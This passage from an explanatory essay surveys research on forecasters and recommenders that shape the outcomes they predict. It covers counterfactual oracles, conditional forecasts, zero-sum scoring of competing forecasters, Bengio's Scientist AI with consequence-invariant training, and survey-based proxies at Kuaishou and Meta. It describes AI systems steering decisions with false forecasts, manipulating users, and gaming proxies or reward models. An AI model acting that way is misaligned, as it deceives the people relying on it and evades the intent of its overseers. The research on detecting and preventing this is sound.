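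This gap is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants a forecast that people can make wrong by acting on it. A health ministry, for example, would want to know how bad an epidemic will be if nobody hears the warning. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the oracle's planning model, so no real answer has to be withheld.

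Armstrong and O'Rourke's design needs a judge that the oracle can't manipulate, and questions whose answers people can check even when the oracle's answer is hidden. For example, asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors would test the treatment without seeing the oracle's answer. If an answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A recommender can't use the method, because users can't click on recommendations that are hidden from them.

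They also propose an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers. This leaves no room for an elaborate manipulative message, but a one-word answer, such as the name of a share, can still be self-fulfilling.

### Asking what would happen under each choice

Another way to keep the forecaster's influence out of what it is asked to predict is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid as an example. Suppose officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. Then no single forecast can be right, because a forecast above 50% leads to distancing and few infections, and any other forecast leads to many. But a pair of forecasts can be right if it predicts many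 infections without distancing and few with it. The officials choose distancing, and the forecast for that choice comes true.

This works if the forecast affects infections only through the officials' decision. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home, the outcome under each choice again depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues concede that the assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

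Ordinary scoring rewards a forecaster for steering the decisions people make using its forecasts. Suppose traffic on Route A is hard to predict and traffic on Route B is easy. A forecaster that falsely announces a terrible jam on Route A sends every driver to Route B, where it predicts the traffic accurately. The false forecast is never checked, because no one drives on Route A. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions on how forecasts affect decisions, no ordinary scoring rule can prevent this kind of steering.

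The first of their two solutions is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the person deciding, with a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two options, so that the forecaster never gains by steering someone towards a worse one. But the designer must define "turning out well", and a measurable stand-in for it would bring back the original problem of a mis-specified objective.

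The second solution is to stop rewarding predictability by leaving the uncertainty of the event out of the score. If the same forecast f applies to n comparable cases under the same choice, and the event happens in a share p̂ of them, the penalty can be

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The subtraction removes the part of the gap that chance alone would produce, which on average leaves only the penalty for misreporting. The concert website would then lose 0.04 by announcing a certain sell-out and nothing by giving the honest forecast of 60%, so it would no longer benefit from exaggerating.

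The second solution needs at least two comparable cases for each choice, and a newspaper predicting a bank run has only one. It also makes the forecaster indifferent between good and bad outcomes. The newspaper's honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all score the same, so it would have no reason to prefer either panic or calm.

Hudson solves the steering problem with competition. In the intensive care example, where extra care cuts a patient's risk of death from 90% to 20%, a single forecaster scored on squared error does best by reporting a 90% risk without the care and a higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecaster's expected error is 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it had reported honestly and the hospital had given the care.

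Now suppose there are two forecasters, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. Making the outcome easier to predict helps both equally, so neither score rises. But if one forecaster lies, the other scores higher by being honest. Suppose one claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, and the other honestly reports 20%. If the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each option, it provides the care, and the expected error is 0.16 for the honest forecaster and 0.72 for the dishonest one. If both lie in the same way, both score zero, and either could do better by being honest.

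Hudson proves that zero-sum scoring of two or more forecasters leads the decision-maker to the best option. Among scoring rules that treat all forecasters, options and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can do this, so this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. In the toy simulation with eight actions, training on the zero-sum score prevented models from learning to steer the decision-maker and reduced steering in models that had already learned it. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, zero-sum training reduced steering faster than removing the reward for it.

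The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same things, and Hudson leaves relaxing that assumption to future work. The decision-maker also has to follow a fixed rule for handling disagreement between forecasts. A doctor with two conflicting forecasts might reasonably want to average them, but the proof for averaging covers only two forecasters and certain kinds of preferences.

### Would a "Scientist AI" have no reason to influence people?

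AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build a powerful predictor that has no lasting goals. They introduced the idea as Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would develop theories to explain its data and use them to estimate the probability of answers to questions. It would not act or be aware of its own situation. Even in this first proposal, they acknowledged that such a system might become goal-directed despite its design.

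Earlier work mostly assumed that a pure predictor would be myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can instead of choosing early outputs that make later predictions easier. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make this assumption in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, but they also say that if all we know about a model is that it learned to predict, it could do anything in situations unlike its training. A safety case therefore has to explain why training would produce a myopic predictor.

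Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to supply that explanation in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Part of their answer is how they prepare the data. If a company claims its product is safe, the data record that the company said so, and the predictor must estimate whether the product is safe. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating people, including their persuasion and flattery.

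The more important part is consequence-invariant training. The training data are fixed in advance, and nothing that happens after people read a prediction may affect the current round of training. Engineers also can't choose between saved versions of the model based on their accuracy in use. The predictor can estimate the effects of publishing a forecast, but training doesn't reward it for causing them. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the design as removing the predictor's incentives to manipulate people or acquire influence.

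That is right about what the training rewards. A prediction can't change data that already exist, so the training objective doesn't include the term that rewards exaggeration in the concert example. The rule against selecting versions also excludes the kind of outer loop that revealed hidden incentives in simulations. And because nobody trains the predictor on people's approval, the training doesn't reward flattery.

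But a model can do things that its training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues respond with a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is small because a serious plot would need many false predictions that all fit together, and that C is small because nothing in the training favours such plots. Both arguments rest on plausibility rather than measurement. They also specify what the data preparation must achieve but give no algorithm for it, so nobody can yet build and test the full design.

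The bound also covers only harms that would take many coordinated errors or very large ones, which is a different danger from the one a news site poses. A predictor that slightly exaggerated the chance of a sell-out or made honest mistakes wouldn't count as dangerous.

The design doesn't prevent influence, either. Outcomes that people observe after one round of training may go into the data for the next, so successive predictors could still drift towards one self-fulfilling forecast, as the newspaper does when it retrains. When several forecasts would each come true if published, Bengio and colleagues have separate software choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit. Someone would then have to specify in those rules that a calm bank is better than a run on it. That seems an improvement on leaving the choice to training, but for forecasts that affect opinions or tastes,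 people would still have to decide which changes in people are acceptable.

A company would also find the rules hard to follow. If it released two versions and kept the one customers preferred, it would be selecting predictors by their effects on people. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) classes Scientist AI among the approaches designed to be safe from the start, and notes that most of these approaches depart significantly from how leading models are usually trained.

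### Asking people what they want

Companies have put much more effort into finding better proxies. The video app Kuaishou now trains part of its ranking system on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users see the question only after watching for seven seconds or half the video, and can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the company's measures of satisfaction in live tests.

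Fewer than one video view in 10,000 produces an answer, because the question appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond. Li and colleagues had to give the answers their own part of the network to keep clicks and watch time from outweighing them.

Other platforms report similar gains. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that surveying users about their interests increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. According to Social Media Today, Meta says its recommendations matched people's true interests 48.3% of the time before the surveys and more than 70% afterwards. If Meta measured true interests with the same surveys, training on them would explain some of that rise. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a survey-based score that a social media platform added to the final stage of its ranking.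 In large live tests, engagement and retention rose and people saw less low-quality content.

Researchers outside the companies have let people describe or build the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time, but a more structured, manual way of asking did not do significantly better than the baseline. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), the feeds that young adults arranged themselves resembled a feed ranked for engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did.

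The evidence is mixed on whether feeds built on stated preferences would become echo chambers, as some people fear. The young adults' own feeds contained about as much content from across the political divide as the engagement feed did, but on Twitter, the simulated feed of tweets that people said they wanted contained less. The young adults had said they wanted politically diverse perspectives, so the difference may be due to who was asked and how.

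A platform can also ask people about their values and rank posts accordingly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests this by reordering posts from people's existing Twitter feeds. Reordering can't bring back posts that Twitter's engagement algorithm has already filtered out.

### How a system can game a better proxy

People answer surveys, just as they click, after the system has had a chance to influence them. A platform could raise its satisfaction score by showing better videos or by making people easier to satisfy. The score can also rise because people who are hard to please leave. If 60 of 100 users are satisfied and 20 of the others quit the app, satisfaction rises from 60% to 75%, even though nothing has improved for those who stay.

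Another weakness is that people give an answer for only about one view in 10,000, so the system has to rank most videos by predicting what people would have said. Strong optimisation then favours videos that satisfy people less than the system predicts, just as a chatbot trained on a reward model learns to exploit that model's mistakes.

The timing of the question affects which kinds of manipulation it can detect. Li and colleagues measured people's immediate experience of a video rather than their lasting interests or values. Someone scrolling past midnight might be satisfied with each video but regret the evening as a whole. Asking the next morning would help reveal that regret. It would also help detect a chatbot's invented restaurant booking, because by then the user would have found out that there was no table.

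Delay doesn't help if the person has come to approve of the change, as Bob and Alice did. Going by people's original wishes instead could trap them, as it trapped Derek.

Companies have reasons to prefer surveys that agree with engagement. Li and colleagues support their questionnaire by showing that satisfied users also watch and interact more, although they introduced it because such behaviour is an unreliable guide to satisfaction. *Retentive Relevance* values survey answers partly for their connection with whether people come back. The successes at Meta and on that platform came with higher engagement, so they don't show what a company would do if people said they would be happier using its app less. If companies launch only the surveys that leave engagement intact, they will favour questions that agree with engagement, which are the least likely to reveal that a feed has been keeping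 people against their better judgement.
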